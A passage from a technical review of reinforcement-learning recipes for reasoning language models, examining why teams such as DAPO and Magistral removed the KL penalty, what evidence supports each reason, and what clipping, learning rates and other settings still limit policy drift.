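| Magistral Medium, *Magistral* | Mistral Medium 3 | Rules for format, answer and length, plus a language classifier | No KL term | Policy diverges regardless; reference copy not worth its cost |
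| *AGPO* | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Checkable answers | 0 | Best of three values tried |
| Listwise Policy Optimization, Qu and colleagues | Several, 1.5B to 14B | Rule | 0 | Follows earlier work |

Five of the eight recipes without a penalty began with Qwen2.5 models. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that these models answer questions even without a prompt template, and that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, prompted this way, solves 69% of a 500-problem sample of MATH before any reinforcement learning. They suspect that Qwen's developers included question-and-answer pairs in the pretraining text. If so, these "base" models are closer to DeepSeek's instruction-tuned reference than their name suggests. A recipe that works on them without a penalty may then be less safe on a model with more to learn.

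### DAPO in detail

Yu and colleagues first ran ordinary GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B and scored 30% on AIME 2024, well below DeepSeek's 47%. They blamed entropy collapse, noisy rewards and unstable training and suspected that DeepSeek's report had left out details that others needed.

DAPO explains its removal of the KL term in one short paragraph. It says that reinforcement learning from human feedback aims to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from the initial model. It argues that a model learning to write long reasoning can end up far from its initial distribution, so the restriction is unnecessary. The paper gives no experiment on this point and is mostly about four other changes.

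One of these, Clip-Higher, raises the upper edge of the clipping range from 1.2 to 1.28 so that rare tokens can gain probability faster. The lower edge stays at 0.8.

Dynamic sampling discards groups in which all 16 responses are right or all are wrong, and keeps generating until it has 512 prompts with mixed results. The discarded groups have no reward signal, so the KL penalty would act alone in them. He and colleagues, who also filter out such groups, explain that they add nothing to the policy loss but can still contribute to a KL or entropy term, which increases that term's relative weight and may destabilize training. Part of the harm attributed to the penalty could therefore come from these groups, and a developer could remove that part by filtering them out while keeping the penalty.

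DAPO's third change is to give every token in the batch the same weight in the loss. GRPO averages over each response first, so in a batch of two responses with 1,000 and 10,000 tokens, a token in the longer one counts a tenth as much. Yu and colleagues noticed that very long responses often contained gibberish and repetition, which GRPO's weighting did little to discourage.

Finally, DAPO treats overlong responses more carefully. A response that hits the length limit may contain sound reasoning, and marking it wrong adds noise to the reward. The team tried leaving such responses out of the loss, and then added a gradual length penalty:

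$$R_{\text{length}}(y)=\begin{cases}0 & |y|\le 16{,}384\\[2pt] \dfrac{16{,}384-|y|}{4{,}096} & 16{,}384<|y|\le 20{,}480\\[4pt] -1 & |y|>20{,}480\end{cases}$$

A correct answer earns 1, so a correct response of 18,432 tokens earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

Mathematical answers can be fractions, roots or formulas, and programs make mistakes when comparing them. Yu and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite the questions so that every answer was an integer. For example, where the original answer to one problem was 11 − 2√6, the rewritten version says that the answer has the form k − m√n and asks for k + m + n, which is 19. The resulting dataset contains about 17,000 problems.

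They report the AIME 2024 score after each addition, averaged over 32 attempts at every problem:

| Configuration | AIME 2024 score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 30 | |
| + leaving out responses cut off at the limit | 36 | 6 |
| + Clip-Higher | 38 | 2 |
| + gradual length penalty | 41 | 3 |
| + equal weight for every token | 42 | 1 |
| + dynamic sampling (complete DAPO) | 50 | 8 |

No row isolates the KL term. The GRPO formula in the paper includes one, but Yu and colleagues don't say whether their baseline run did. If the baseline lacked the penalty, removing it contributed nothing to the 20-point gain. If the baseline had it, they must have dropped it later, at the same step as another change, so the two effects can't be separated. The changes were also added cumulatively, so dynamic sampling might have gained more or less than 8 points if it had come first.

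VAPO's results have the same gap. Yue and colleagues removed each of seven modifications in turn, and the score fell from 60 to between 11 and 55, but the KL penalty was not among the seven. Both recipes show that a model can reach a high score without a penalty, but not how much the penalty would have lowered that score.

### The policy diverges anyway

Yu and colleagues and Mistral's researchers both cite divergence from the starting model as a reason to drop the KL penalty. In DAPO, Yu and colleagues argue that long reasoning requires a policy unlike the starting model, which implies that the penalty restrains the policy too much. Mistral's researchers argue in *Magistral* that the policy "diverges substantially regardless" under GRPO, so keeping a reference copy wastes computation. Their argument implies that the penalty restrains the policy too little.

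Mistral's observation may be explained by how GRPO's pull toward the reference levels off. At β = 0.04, the multiplier rises only from 0.036 to 0.040 as a token goes from 10 times to 1,000 times its probability under the reference. With the log ratio in the reward, that token's own contribution would rise from 0.09 to 0.28 over the same range. A steady reward signal can therefore keep pushing such tokens further from the reference under GRPO.

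Still, the policy doesn't always diverge. When He and colleagues kept a coefficient of 0.001, one-fortieth of DeepSeek's, in the second stage of training, the penalty quickly reduced the policy's divergence from the reference to nearly zero. Whether the penalty keeps the policy close to the reference seems to depend on the starting model, the strength of the reward signal and the details of the loss, and Mistral's statement describes its own set-up.

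A larger coefficient doesn't always make the policy steadier, either. *Few-Shot Vision-Language Reasoning for Satellite Imagery via Verifiable Rewards* (2025) compares β = 0.001 with 0.04 for a model that answers questions about satellite images. At 0.04, responses suddenly became much longer and often nonsensical for about 200 steps, then returned to normal. At 0.001, response length stayed fairly stable, and the model scored 0.7 to 2.4 points higher on three of four tests and 0.6 points lower on the fourth. The instability may have arisen because GRPO's penalty pulls very strongly on tokens that have become much rarer than under the reference model, but the comparison doesn't test this.

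If the policy did diverge despite the penalty, that would show that the penalty was too weak in that run to keep the policy close. A developer could respond by raising the coefficient, changing the estimator or dropping the penalty. To conclude that no restraint is needed, one must also show that the divergence does no harm, and neither Yu and colleagues nor Mistral's researchers argue this when they explain why they removed the penalty.

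A policy has to diverge somewhat from the reference to become more accurate, but the rest of the divergence may have little to do with getting the answer right. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) reports that, in machine translation without the penalty, responses first became shorter and later tended to grow. Much of the improvement in translation quality came in the first 400 steps, before the substantial growth in length. The longer responses departed from the reference, but the model apparently didn't need them to translate better. Competition mathematics may be different, since long working is more useful for a hard proof-like calculation.

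The DAPO argument also depends on the starting model. A base model that writes short solutions has to change a great deal to produce 10,000 tokens of checking and backtracking. The models that He and colleagues used already wrote at that length. Staying near the reference would have preserved their long reasoning, so He and colleagues needed a different reason to remove the penalty and looked for one in an experiment.

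Even a very weak KL penalty can help keep a run stable. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), removing the penalty easily led to collapse on questions about spatial relations, and a coefficient of 0.0001 was enough to prevent it.

### A rule leaves less to exploit

Liu, Chen and colleagues give the clearest version of this argument. The KL penalty was meant to keep the policy where a learned reward model's scores are reliable. A rule-based reward stays accurate however much the policy changes, so they see no purpose for the penalty when the reward is rule-based.

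Hu and colleagues claim that a minimal reward leaves "no room for potential reward hacking". In preliminary experiments, they found that more complicated reward functions were unnecessary and could give the model ways to cheat. Yu and colleagues also chose a rule-based reward because reward models are prone to hacking, but they don't give this as a reason for dropping the KL term.

This argument is sound for learned reward models, since a program that checks answers won't accept 18 when the answer is 19, whatever else the policy writes. But it addresses only one of the penalty's original purposes. Jaques and colleagues had no learned reward model in their music experiment, and used the KL term because their hand-written rules covered only part of what makes a good melody. A rule that checks a final answer also covers only part of what makes a good solution. It gives the same reward to a clear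 derivation, a lucky guess and a solution that mixes languages, as long as the final answer is correct.

Mistral met the last of these. In early experiments without any constraint on language, the model often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words in one response. The team translated a tenth of its English problems into six other languages and added a reward of 0.1 when the problem, the reasoning and the answer were all in the same language. The complete reward in *Magistral* thus has four parts:

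- 0.1 for following the required format, without which the response earns nothing.
- A further 0.9 for a correct mathematical answer, or for code that passes the tests.
- A deduction of up to 0.1 as the response approaches the length limit.
- A bonus of 0.1 for consistent language, as judged by fastText, a trained text classifier.

Because it uses a classifier, even this reward has a small learned component, whose outputs could in principle become less reliable as the policy changes. The design also shows how a specific reward can replace a general restraint. A KL penalty discourages every departure from the reference model, including ones nobody has thought of, while a reward for consistent language corrects one known fault without slowing other changes. Developers who choose specific terms like this have to notice each problem before they can correct it.

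Teams also have to work to make the rule reliable. Yu and colleagues rewrote their answers as integers. Hu and colleagues excluded proofs and multiple-choice questions because their rule could not assess them well. Mistral filtered 699,000 mathematical problems down to 38,000, and removed those where the model's attempts mostly agreed with one another but contradicted the answer listed as correct. For code, it threw out unreliable tests and corrected others. The argument for dropping the penalty therefore applies better to data cleaned this way than to a new task with a hastily written checker.

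Even a perfectly accurate reward on the training problems doesn't guarantee improvement on other problems. Yu and colleagues observed that the final training reward often had little correlation with accuracy on held-out problems, which they interpreted as overfitting. This isn't reward hacking, since the model did solve the training problems, but it means that an accurate reward doesn't by itself justify optimizing without limit.

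### What the reference copy costs

A KL penalty requires keeping a second copy of the model in memory and running it on every response in the training batch. Liu, Chen and colleagues; Hu and colleagues; and Mistral's researchers all mention this overhead. Hu and colleagues give no figure for it, and neither do Mistral's researchers in the paragraph of *Magistral* where they call it unjustified.

The weights of a model with 32 billion parameters, stored at two bytes per parameter, occupy 64 GB. Training also requires gradients, a more precise copy of the parameters and two running averages for the optimizer, which bring the total to around 16 bytes per parameter, or 512 GB. The reference model isn't trained, so it needs only 64 GB for its weights. This adds about an eighth to the memory for the model's training state, or less if the program moves the reference model to ordinary system memory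 between uses.

A common rule of thumb is that a model uses two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes or generates, and another four to calculate the gradient. Generating a response and then training on it therefore takes 2 + 6 = 8 operations per parameter per token. Running the reference model adds 2, which is 25% more arithmetic. Running time should increase by less, because a model has to generate a response one token at a time but can process a finished one in a single pass, which uses the hardware far more efficiently.

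| | Policy | Reference | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for a 32B model | about 512 GB | about 64 GB | 12.5% |
| Operations per parameter and token | about 8 | about 2 | 25% |

These estimates leave out much that affects a real system, such as the memory used during generation, but they suggest a noticeable though hardly prohibitive overhead. In DAPO, each round has 512 × 16 = 8,192 responses of up to 20,480 tokens, so a reference model would have to process up to 168 million tokens per round.

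The same teams accepted larger compute and memory demands elsewhere when a component improved their results. DAPO generates extra responses and discards whole groups of them, because dynamic sampling reached the same score in less time. Hu and colleagues kept PPO's value network, which takes up far more memory than a frozen reference model because it has to be trained. Saving the resources used by the reference model is a strong reason to drop the KL penalty only if the penalty brings little benefit, so the saving can't establish by itself that the penalty is useless.

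Saving memory and computation helps explain why developers chose exactly zero over a very small number. The reference model uses as much of both at β = 0.0001 as at 0.04, so developers save nothing until the coefficient is zero. Hu and colleagues add that removing the penalty also leaves one less setting to tune and less code to maintain.

### Slower learning, and how zero became a convention

Of the four claims, these teams directly tested only the one that the penalty slows learning. Hu and colleagues compared runs with and without KL terms and got the best results without them, and He and colleagues found that the penalty stopped their model from improving much in later training. *AGPO* reports a smaller test of coefficients of 0, 0.0005 and 0.001. With no penalty, the model solved 30.1% of AIME 2024 problems on a single attempt, compared with 28.5% at 0.001. On MATH the figures were 77.2%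 and 76.3%. With 256 attempts per problem, the differences were below one point on all five test sets. Training without the penalty for hundreds of steps eventually caused a noticeable decline, but zero was still the best setting in practice.

If the penalty slows learning, it does restrain the policy, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the policy diverges regardless. Both claims can be true of a single run only in a weaker form, where the penalty slows learning somewhat but still fails to keep the policy close to the reference model. That would be the worst combination for a developer and a good reason to change or drop the penalty, but none of the papers measured both effects at several coefficients and reported that result.

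| Reason | Who gives it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The policy diverges anyway | Yu and colleagues; *Magistral* | Argument and an observation without figures; contradicted in one set-up by He and colleagues |
| A rule leaves less to exploit | Liu, Chen and colleagues | Argument; holds for errors of a learned reward model |
| The reference copy costs too much | Liu, Chen and colleagues; Hu and colleagues; *Magistral* | Certain in kind, stated without a measured figure |
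| The penalty slows learning | Hu and colleagues; He and colleagues | Direct comparisons of training runs |

Later papers often cite earlier decisions to drop the penalty rather than evidence that dropping it helps. Liu, Chen and colleagues set β to zero in all their experiments, so they had no comparison of their own, and cited Hu and colleagues for the possibility that this improves performance. Mistral's researchers named all three earlier recipes as the work they built on. Qu and colleagues still describe the KL-penalized objective as the standard one, then set β to zero and cite DAPO, whose results don't isolate the effect of removing the penalty. Several of these teams adopted what others had done, so their shared choice isn't independent confirmation that removing the penalty helps.

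Not all developers removed the penalty, and some made it much smaller instead. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which applies GRPO to a range of open base models, kept a KL term in its objective in the same month that DAPO appeared. A few months later, the satellite-imagery work used a coefficient of 0.001 and called DeepSeek's setting of 0.04 the "original default value".

These recipes all come from developers who publish their methods, so counting them can't show how common the penalty is at companies that keep such settings private. Yu and colleagues undertook DAPO partly because OpenAI had withheld key training details from its announcement of the o1 reasoning model, as had DeepSeek from its report on R1.

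## Experiments on whether the penalty slows learning

The KL penalty might make a model take longer to reach a given score, or lower the score at which it stops improving. The objective gives little reason to expect a lower final score, because even at β = 0.04 the optimal policy under reverse KL answers almost every question correctly. But training may never come close to that policy, so developers have to compare runs with and without the penalty.

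### Comparisons with and without the penalty

Hu and colleagues tested the penalty in its two usual places, the reward and the loss. They trained their 7-billion-parameter model with different combinations of the two and averaged its accuracy on MATH500 (a 500-problem sample of MATH), AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. They used these tests because a penalty in the reward changes the training reward, which makes reward curves hard to compare. The model trained with neither penalty had the highest average accuracy, and its responses lengthened the most.

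The paper presents the result as curves and doesn't state the coefficients, so it's unclear whether a weaker penalty would have closed the gap. In each round, the team sampled 64 responses to each of 128 questions and made a single policy update on all 8,192. Every response came from the current policy, so the missing importance weight that can distort GRPO's KL term can't explain the gap.

The difference in length has a likely cause, at least for the penalty in the reward. Hu and colleagues chose PPO settings that give each token full credit for everything that happens later in the response. With the penalty in the reward, the advantage of the token at position t is

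$$A_t=R-V_t-\beta\sum_{s=t}^{|y|}\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_s|x,y_{<s})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_s|x,y_{<s})},$$

where V_t is the value network's prediction of the reward still to come, net of penalties. Each additional token adds to the expected penalty, so the penalty also discourages length, even if the extra text is harmless or useful. A penalty in the loss, averaged over tokens, has no such direct cost per token, so the shorter responses in those runs need another explanation.

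An earlier experiment by the same team suggests that the result isn't limited to Qwen's base models. The team used a Llama 3.1 model that had already been instruction-tuned and trained further on worked reasoning, and the most stable run again had no KL loss. However, the team changed other training settings during these early experiments, so their results are less comparable with the main ones.

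He and colleagues measured the policy's divergence as well as its accuracy. They first trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with k3 in the loss at β = 0.001. They then started two runs from the resulting checkpoint with a limit of 16,000 tokens per response, one at β = 0.001 and one at zero. In the run that kept the penalty, the divergence fell rapidly towards zero, and accuracy on AIME 2024 improved little once the policy had become very similar to the reference.

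This is good evidence that the penalty restrained the policy, but it is puzzling that the same coefficient had let the policy move away from the reference in the first stage. The change in the length limit may explain the difference. In a related run from the same starting model, without the penalty, He and colleagues found that training with an 8,000-token limit cut the average response from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400. Responses that hit the limit received no reward, so training strongly favored shorter responses than the reference model's. Doubling the limit would have weakened that effect without changing the strength of the penalty.

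The loss formula suggests another possible cause of the stall. As printed, it sums the KL term over every prompt in the batch but the reward term only over groups with both correct and incorrect responses, so the remaining groups would contribute only the penalty. This may be a notation error, since the team says elsewhere that it filters out such groups. If the code followed the formula, part of the stall came from updates that contained no reward signal.

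The penalty's effect also depends on the reference model. Throughout the second stage, the penalty measured distance from the original model, so it worked against what the policy had learned in the first stage. If the team had used the first-stage checkpoint as a new reference, as some later recipes do, the divergence would have started at zero. Their comparison shows that a penalty with an outdated reference can hold a model back, but it doesn't test one with a recent reference.

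The third comparison comes from *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025), which trained QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. A correct kernel earned 0.3 plus its speed relative to a standard implementation, so the reward had no fixed maximum. During training, the model wrote four successive versions of each kernel and received the test results after each attempt.

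Baronio and colleagues tried the penalty because long runs became unstable. QwQ-32B always begins its reasoning with "Okay,", but after about 40 steps it produced openings such as "Okay Amigos, so I need to optimize this 3D tensor-matrix multiplication". Repetitive nonsense followed some steps later. The team added a KL loss with β = 0.001 and then 0.01, and found that it slowed learning without making training any more stable. In their plot, the reward levels off with β = 0.001. They delayed the nonsense until step 100 by tightly limiting the size of the gradient and dividing the loss by a constant instead of by each response's length.

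A plateau in this project could have other causes, however. When the team trained the model to write each kernel in one attempt, with β already at zero, the reward also levelled off after 50 steps. They attributed this to the model having no chance to repair nearly correct kernels. Changing the weight of correctness in the reward also produced plateaus. The penalty comparison tracks reward during training, not the speed of code written for new tasks, so it can't show how much the penalty would have hurt the final model.

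### Progress with the penalty still on

Models can still learn with a KL coefficient of 0.001. In *Self-Aligned Reward*, Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used this value for both PPO and GRPO when they trained four small models on mathematics for 500 steps, with responses of up to 4,096 tokens. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems and average response length for runs rewarded only for correct answers.

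| Model | Before training | After PPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 41.5%, 825 tokens | 49.0%, 930 tokens | 53.4%, 763 tokens |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.0%, 765 tokens | 67.3%, 1,333 tokens | 69.1%, 1,031 tokens |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 35.2%, 850 tokens | 40.2%, 799 tokens | 45.9%, 448 tokens |
| Gemma3-1B | 22.6%, 1,097 tokens | 29.7%, 1,573 tokens | 31.8%, 1,866 tokens |

GRPO raised the four models' accuracy by 9 to 16 points with the penalty on, though they might have gained more without it. Responses also grew longer. On old AIME problems, Qwen3-4B's average response went from 1,281 to 2,113 tokens after GRPO, and its accuracy rose from 20% to 30%. All four models started reinforcement learning from the reference model and wrote fairly short answers, which may be why they avoided the stall that He and colleagues saw in a second stage of training.

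Other choices had sizable effects at the same β. On Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO scored 4.4 points higher than PPO. Han and colleagues then added a bonus for responses that are much more probable with the question than without it. This raised GRPO's accuracy on that model by another 0.8 points, to 54.1%, and shortened its responses by 21%, to 602 tokens. The test sets differ, but such changes to a recipe could easily mask a penalty effect as small as the one in *AGPO*, which was under two points.

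Accuracy may not consistently rise or fall as β increases. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, Lian (2025) trained models on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and tested them on general reasoning problems. The KL coefficient had a non-monotonic effect on accuracy, whereas in Shah and colleagues' mathematics runs, lower values gave higher scores.

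Lian got the best overall results from DAPO, which has no KL term, but only with dynamic sampling turned off. Dynamic sampling had brought the largest gain in DAPO's original experiments. If its value depends so much on the set-up, the value of the KL penalty may too.

### Why a penalty might hold back the tokens that matter

Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, offer an explanation for slow learning. They studied a small language model on a simple arithmetic task and found that a few "critical tokens" strongly affected whether the final answer was right. They then modified the KL penalty to allow more exploration on these tokens, which made reinforcement learning more efficient.

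Suppose a solution depends on one choice, such as whether to carry a digit, and the reference model gives the correct choice a probability of only 1%. Raising that probability to 90% in the policy adds 3.8 nats of reverse KL divergence. If the reference probability were 40%, raising it to 90% would add 0.55 nats. A small, harmless change in wording might add only 0.01 nats. The penalty is therefore largest where the reference gives the correct choice a very low probability, which is also where changing the policy would improve its accuracy most.

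Whether this slows training noticeably depends on β. Let p be the policy's probability of making the correct choice and q the reference's. With a reward of 1 or 0 and an exact reverse KL penalty, the gradient of the objective with respect to the log-odds of p is

$$p(1-p)\left[1-\beta\left(\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{q}{1-q}\right)\right].$$

The 1 inside the brackets comes from the reward and the rest from the penalty. At the start, p equals q, so the penalty has no effect. When p has risen from 1% to 90%, the log-odds of p and q differ by 6.8, so the penalty weakens the gradient by 27% at β = 0.04 and by 0.7% at β = 0.001.

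Removing the penalty doesn't fix the slow start, because the policy would still rarely make the correct choice and training would rarely have a success to reinforce. When the probability p of that choice is 0.01, the factor p(1 − p) is about 0.01, compared with 0.25 at even odds. In GRPO, most groups of eight would contain no correct answer.

For a single token, then, the explanation works at β = 0.04 but not at 0.001, where both He and colleagues and Baronio and colleagues saw learning stall. The thousands of other tokens may explain why it stalled there. GRPO rewards every token of a correct response equally, even those that had nothing to do with the answer. Much of the effect on these irrelevant tokens cancels out over many responses, while the penalty keeps pulling in the same direction. Common optimizers such as AdamW, which Hu and colleagues used, also divide each parameter's step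 by the recent size of its gradient. A small but steady pull can therefore have more effect than its coefficient suggests when the reward signal becomes weak.

None of the three comparisons tests these possibilities. One way to test them would be to measure the divergence separately at decisive and unimportant tokens and check where the penalty reduced it. The arithmetic experiment is also very different from a 32-billion-parameter model writing code. Its result supports making the penalty more selective at least as much as it supports removing it.

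### What the runs held fixed

In all three comparisons, the KL penalty that the team used slowed learning. The comparisons covered different starting models and both mathematics and code. It is much harder to estimate the size of the effect or to say that a well-chosen penalty would also slow learning.

| Comparison | β | Policy updates per batch | Result with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Not stated | 1 | Lower average on three tests, less growth in length |
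| He and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.001 | 2 | Divergence near zero, AIME 2024 accuracy stalls |
| Baronio and colleagues, QwQ-32B | 0.001 and 0.01 | 2 | Slower learning, no gain in stability |

None of the teams reports repeating its comparison with different random seeds, which would show how much two otherwise identical runs can differ. Small test sets also add noise. He et al. sampled eight answers to each of the 30 AIME problems, 240 in total. At 60% accuracy, the standard error from sampling alone could be as high as 3.2 points for one score and 4.5 points for the difference between two. A gap that persists over many checkpoints is more convincing than a single score, but it could still come from an unlucky run.

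The length of a run can also change which setting looks best. When He and colleagues varied the number of policy updates per batch, a single update improved accuracy more slowly at first than two or four, but reached higher accuracy in the end. The single-update baseline ran for 2,700 steps. Baronio and colleagues limited their comparisons to 40 or 50 steps because each full run took several days. A penalty that slows learning in the first 50 steps might no longer hold the model back by step 2,000, or it might hold it back more.

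Results may also depend on the training questions. He and colleagues found this with a different term in the loss, an entropy bonus. With its coefficient fixed at 0.001, entropy fell steadily on one mathematics dataset and rose steadily on another. The KL coefficient could be just as sensitive to the dataset, but none of the three teams repeated its main comparison on a second dataset with everything else unchanged.

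The choice of learning rate could also bias the comparison. A penalized policy may tolerate larger steps, because the penalty opposes some of the drift that makes large steps risky. If a team chooses its learning rate for runs without a penalty and then adds one, the penalized run may learn slowly only because its steps are too small. None of the three studies describes tuning β and the learning rate together. They also tested little variety in the type of penalty, since He and colleagues used only k3 in the loss, and all three measured distance from a fixed reference.

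A fairer test would tune the learning rate separately for each β, repeat every run with several seeds, and continue until accuracy stopped rising. It would also plot accuracy against divergence from the reference, much as Tang and Munos plotted training reward against divergence to compare estimators. If the penalized and unpenalized runs followed the same curve, the penalty would only be delaying progress. If the penalized run reached higher accuracy at the same divergence, the penalty would be preventing unnecessary changes to the policy.

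## What still limits the policy when the penalty is gone

Without the KL penalty, no term in the training objective refers to the starting model. Other parts of a recipe still limit how much the policy changes in one update or one round. But these limits apply relative to a new snapshot of the policy each round, so they don't cap its total distance from the starting model. That distance depends on how long training runs and how consistently the updates push in one direction.

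### How small steps add up

Clipping is the main restraint left in GRPO and DAPO. If a token's probability starts at 0.01 and rises every round by the usual limit, a factor of 1.2, it is 0.01 × 1.2ⁿ after n rounds. It reaches 1 in the 26th round, since ln 100 / ln 1.2 ≈ 25.3. With DAPO's upper limit of 1.28, it takes 19 rounds.

| Rounds | Upper limit 1.2 | Upper limit 1.28 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
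| 5 | 2.5% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 6.2% | 11.8% |
| 15 | 15.4% | 40.6% |
| 19 | 31.9% | 100% |
| 26 | 100% | 100% |

The lower limit also compounds. A token with probability 0.9 that loses a fifth of its probability each round falls below 0.01 in 21 rounds.

Few tokens change in probability this steadily. A comma appears in both correct and incorrect responses, so most of the updates to its probability cancel out. But if a token reliably improves the chance of success, its probability keeps moving in the same direction, and training lasts much longer than 26 rounds. A run by He and colleagues with one update per batch lasted 2,700 rounds.

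### Wider clipping and entropy collapse

DAPO's wider limit was a response to entropy collapse. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

$$H(\pi)=-\sum_{a}\pi(a)\ln\pi(a).$$

The entropy of a choice between two tokens is 0.69 nats at even odds, 0.33 at 90 to 10, and only 0.06 at 99 to 1. *DAPO* reports that entropy fell quickly in early runs with ordinary PPO and GRPO, until the responses in some groups were nearly identical. Responses in such a group usually get identical rewards too, so the policy learns nothing from them.

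Yu and colleagues blamed the upper clipping limit. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping never slows its rise. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Likely tokens can therefore become almost certain within a round, while unlikely alternatives barely become more likely. The tokens that reached the upper limit had a mean probability below 0.2.

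Raising the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28, with the lower limit still at 0.8, also means that the largest allowed rise followed by the largest allowed fall leaves a token at 102% of its original probability instead of 96%. The team didn't loosen the lower limit because they expected that to push token probabilities towards zero and narrow the range of responses. Entropy stayed higher after the change, and they found that a slow rise in entropy was associated with better performance. Very high entropy often came with gibberish and repetition.

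In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with each limit lifted separately, and then with both lifted, only for tokens whose probability under the rollout policy was below 0.1. Lifting the upper limit kept entropy high but hardly sped up learning. Lifting the lower one made early learning much faster, but entropy then collapsed, as Yu and colleagues had feared. Lifting both worked best. In five larger experiments, GRPO with a widened upper limit consistently had excessively high entropy. The wider range counteracts entropy collapse but doesn't pull entropy towards any particular level, whereas a reference penalty pulls the policy back towards the starting model's probability distribution.

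### Why the clipping range is not a boundary

Clipping removes the reward's incentive to move a token's probability past a limit, but the probability can still pass it. All tokens share the same parameters, so updates meant for other tokens can push it over. Optimizers such as AdamW also follow an average of recent gradients, so the probability can keep moving after the token's own gradient has become zero. A single large step can also jump over the limit, because every round starts with ratios near 1, where there is nothing to clip. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that once the probability is past the limit, clipping does nothing to bring it back.

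The probability ratio is also a poor measure of how much the policy has changed. Qi and colleagues compare a token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 with one whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The first token has a ratio of 100, far outside the clipping range, although its probability rose by less than one percentage point. The second token's probability fell by 19 points, but its ratio of 0.81 is still within the range.

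The problem is worse because one program usually generates the responses and another trains the model, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities even with identical parameters. For rare tokens, this difference alone can produce large ratios. Qi and colleagues found that the tokens GRPO clipped most often included many numbers, mathematical symbols and words that help structure an argument, such as "Wait" and "Since".

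### Learning rates, update counts and stopping times

Developers also keep the steps small, as in DAPO, which uses a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. AdamW changes a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, so 1,000 steps in one direction move it by about 0.001, and 1,000 steps in random directions move it by about 0.00003. A lower rate slows the policy down but doesn't limit how far it can go, because twice as many steps at half the rate can cover the same distance.

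A low learning rate doesn't guarantee stability either. Qi and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already sometimes solve, so a stable method should eventually reach 100% accuracy on them. Two methods that didn't limit how far the policy could move from the rollout policy collapsed even at a very low learning rate.

Gradient-norm clipping, which is separate from the clipping of ratios, shrinks an unusually large update. If the gradient g is longer than a chosen length c, the program replaces it with

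$$g\cdot\frac{c}{\lVert g\rVert}.$$

Gradient clipping protects against a single bad batch. It has less effect on a steady drift, partly because AdamW divides by the recent size of the gradient, which undoes a constant reduction. In Baronio and colleagues' work on GPU code, a change that included a tight clipping limit delayed nonsensical output but didn't prevent it.

Making fewer updates per batch keeps the policy closer to the one that generated the responses. DAPO makes 16 updates per batch and Open-Reasoner-Zero makes one. But fewer updates are not always safer. In *Target Policy Optimization*, Kaddour (2026) varied how many passes GRPO made over each batch when training a small network to reverse sequences. The final error was 4.3% with one pass, 37.6% with two, 6.3% with four and 1.1% with sixteen. These figures are averaged over 30 random seeds, so a few bad runs probably don't explain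 the pattern.

An entropy bonus adds αH(π) to the objective, with a coefficient α. For a vocabulary of V tokens,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{uniform})=\ln V-H(\pi),$$

so the bonus is itself a KL penalty whose reference gives every token the same probability. It favours variety but has no information about which tokens make sense. This is why Ziegler and colleagues got more varied gibberish when they tried one in place of their usual penalty.

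DAPO drops groups of responses that all receive the same reward, which keeps the number of informative prompts constant and makes updates less noisy. Dropping them doesn't otherwise restrain the policy, because they contribute no gradient without a KL term.

Early stopping limits the total distance the policy moves from the initial model by ending training. Yu and colleagues tracked response length and accuracy on held-out problems to judge whether a run was deteriorating. This monitoring works only for damage that the chosen measurements can detect. For example, a model may lose its ability to write clear explanations while its mathematics score is still rising.

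### Penalties on distance from the recent policy

Some recipes keep a KL penalty but measure it from the rollout policy. One example is Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its developers used online policy mirror descent, in which each round aims at the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k),$$

where π_k is the policy at the start of round k, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. This is the earlier penalized objective with a recent snapshot in place of the frozen reference, so its solution has the same form:

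$$\pi_{k+1}(y|x)\propto\pi_k(y|x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\tau}.$$

*Towards Better Training Signal* (2026) gives the general version with advantages instead of rewards. The result is the same because subtracting the same number from the rewards of all responses to a prompt has no effect once the probabilities are rescaled.

Training can't solve this exactly for a language model, so it takes gradient steps on sampled responses. Yao and colleagues identify the squared log ratio, (ln ρ)², as the penalty in the Kimi models. Multiplied by ½, this is the k2 estimate of the KL divergence. Using k2 as a loss term gives the correct reverse KL gradient when the responses come from the current policy.

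The formula also shows how much total movement such a penalty allows. If every round reached its optimum, K rounds would produce

$$\pi_K(y|x)\propto\pi_0(y|x)\,e^{K R(x,y)/\tau}.$$

This is exactly the optimum of the original objective with β = τ/K. So a constant penalty on each round's movement acts as a penalty on total distance that weakens with every round. If τ = 1 and the starting model solves a problem 1% of the time, the success rate would be 60% after five rounds (equivalent to β = 0.2) and 99.6% after ten (β = 0.1).

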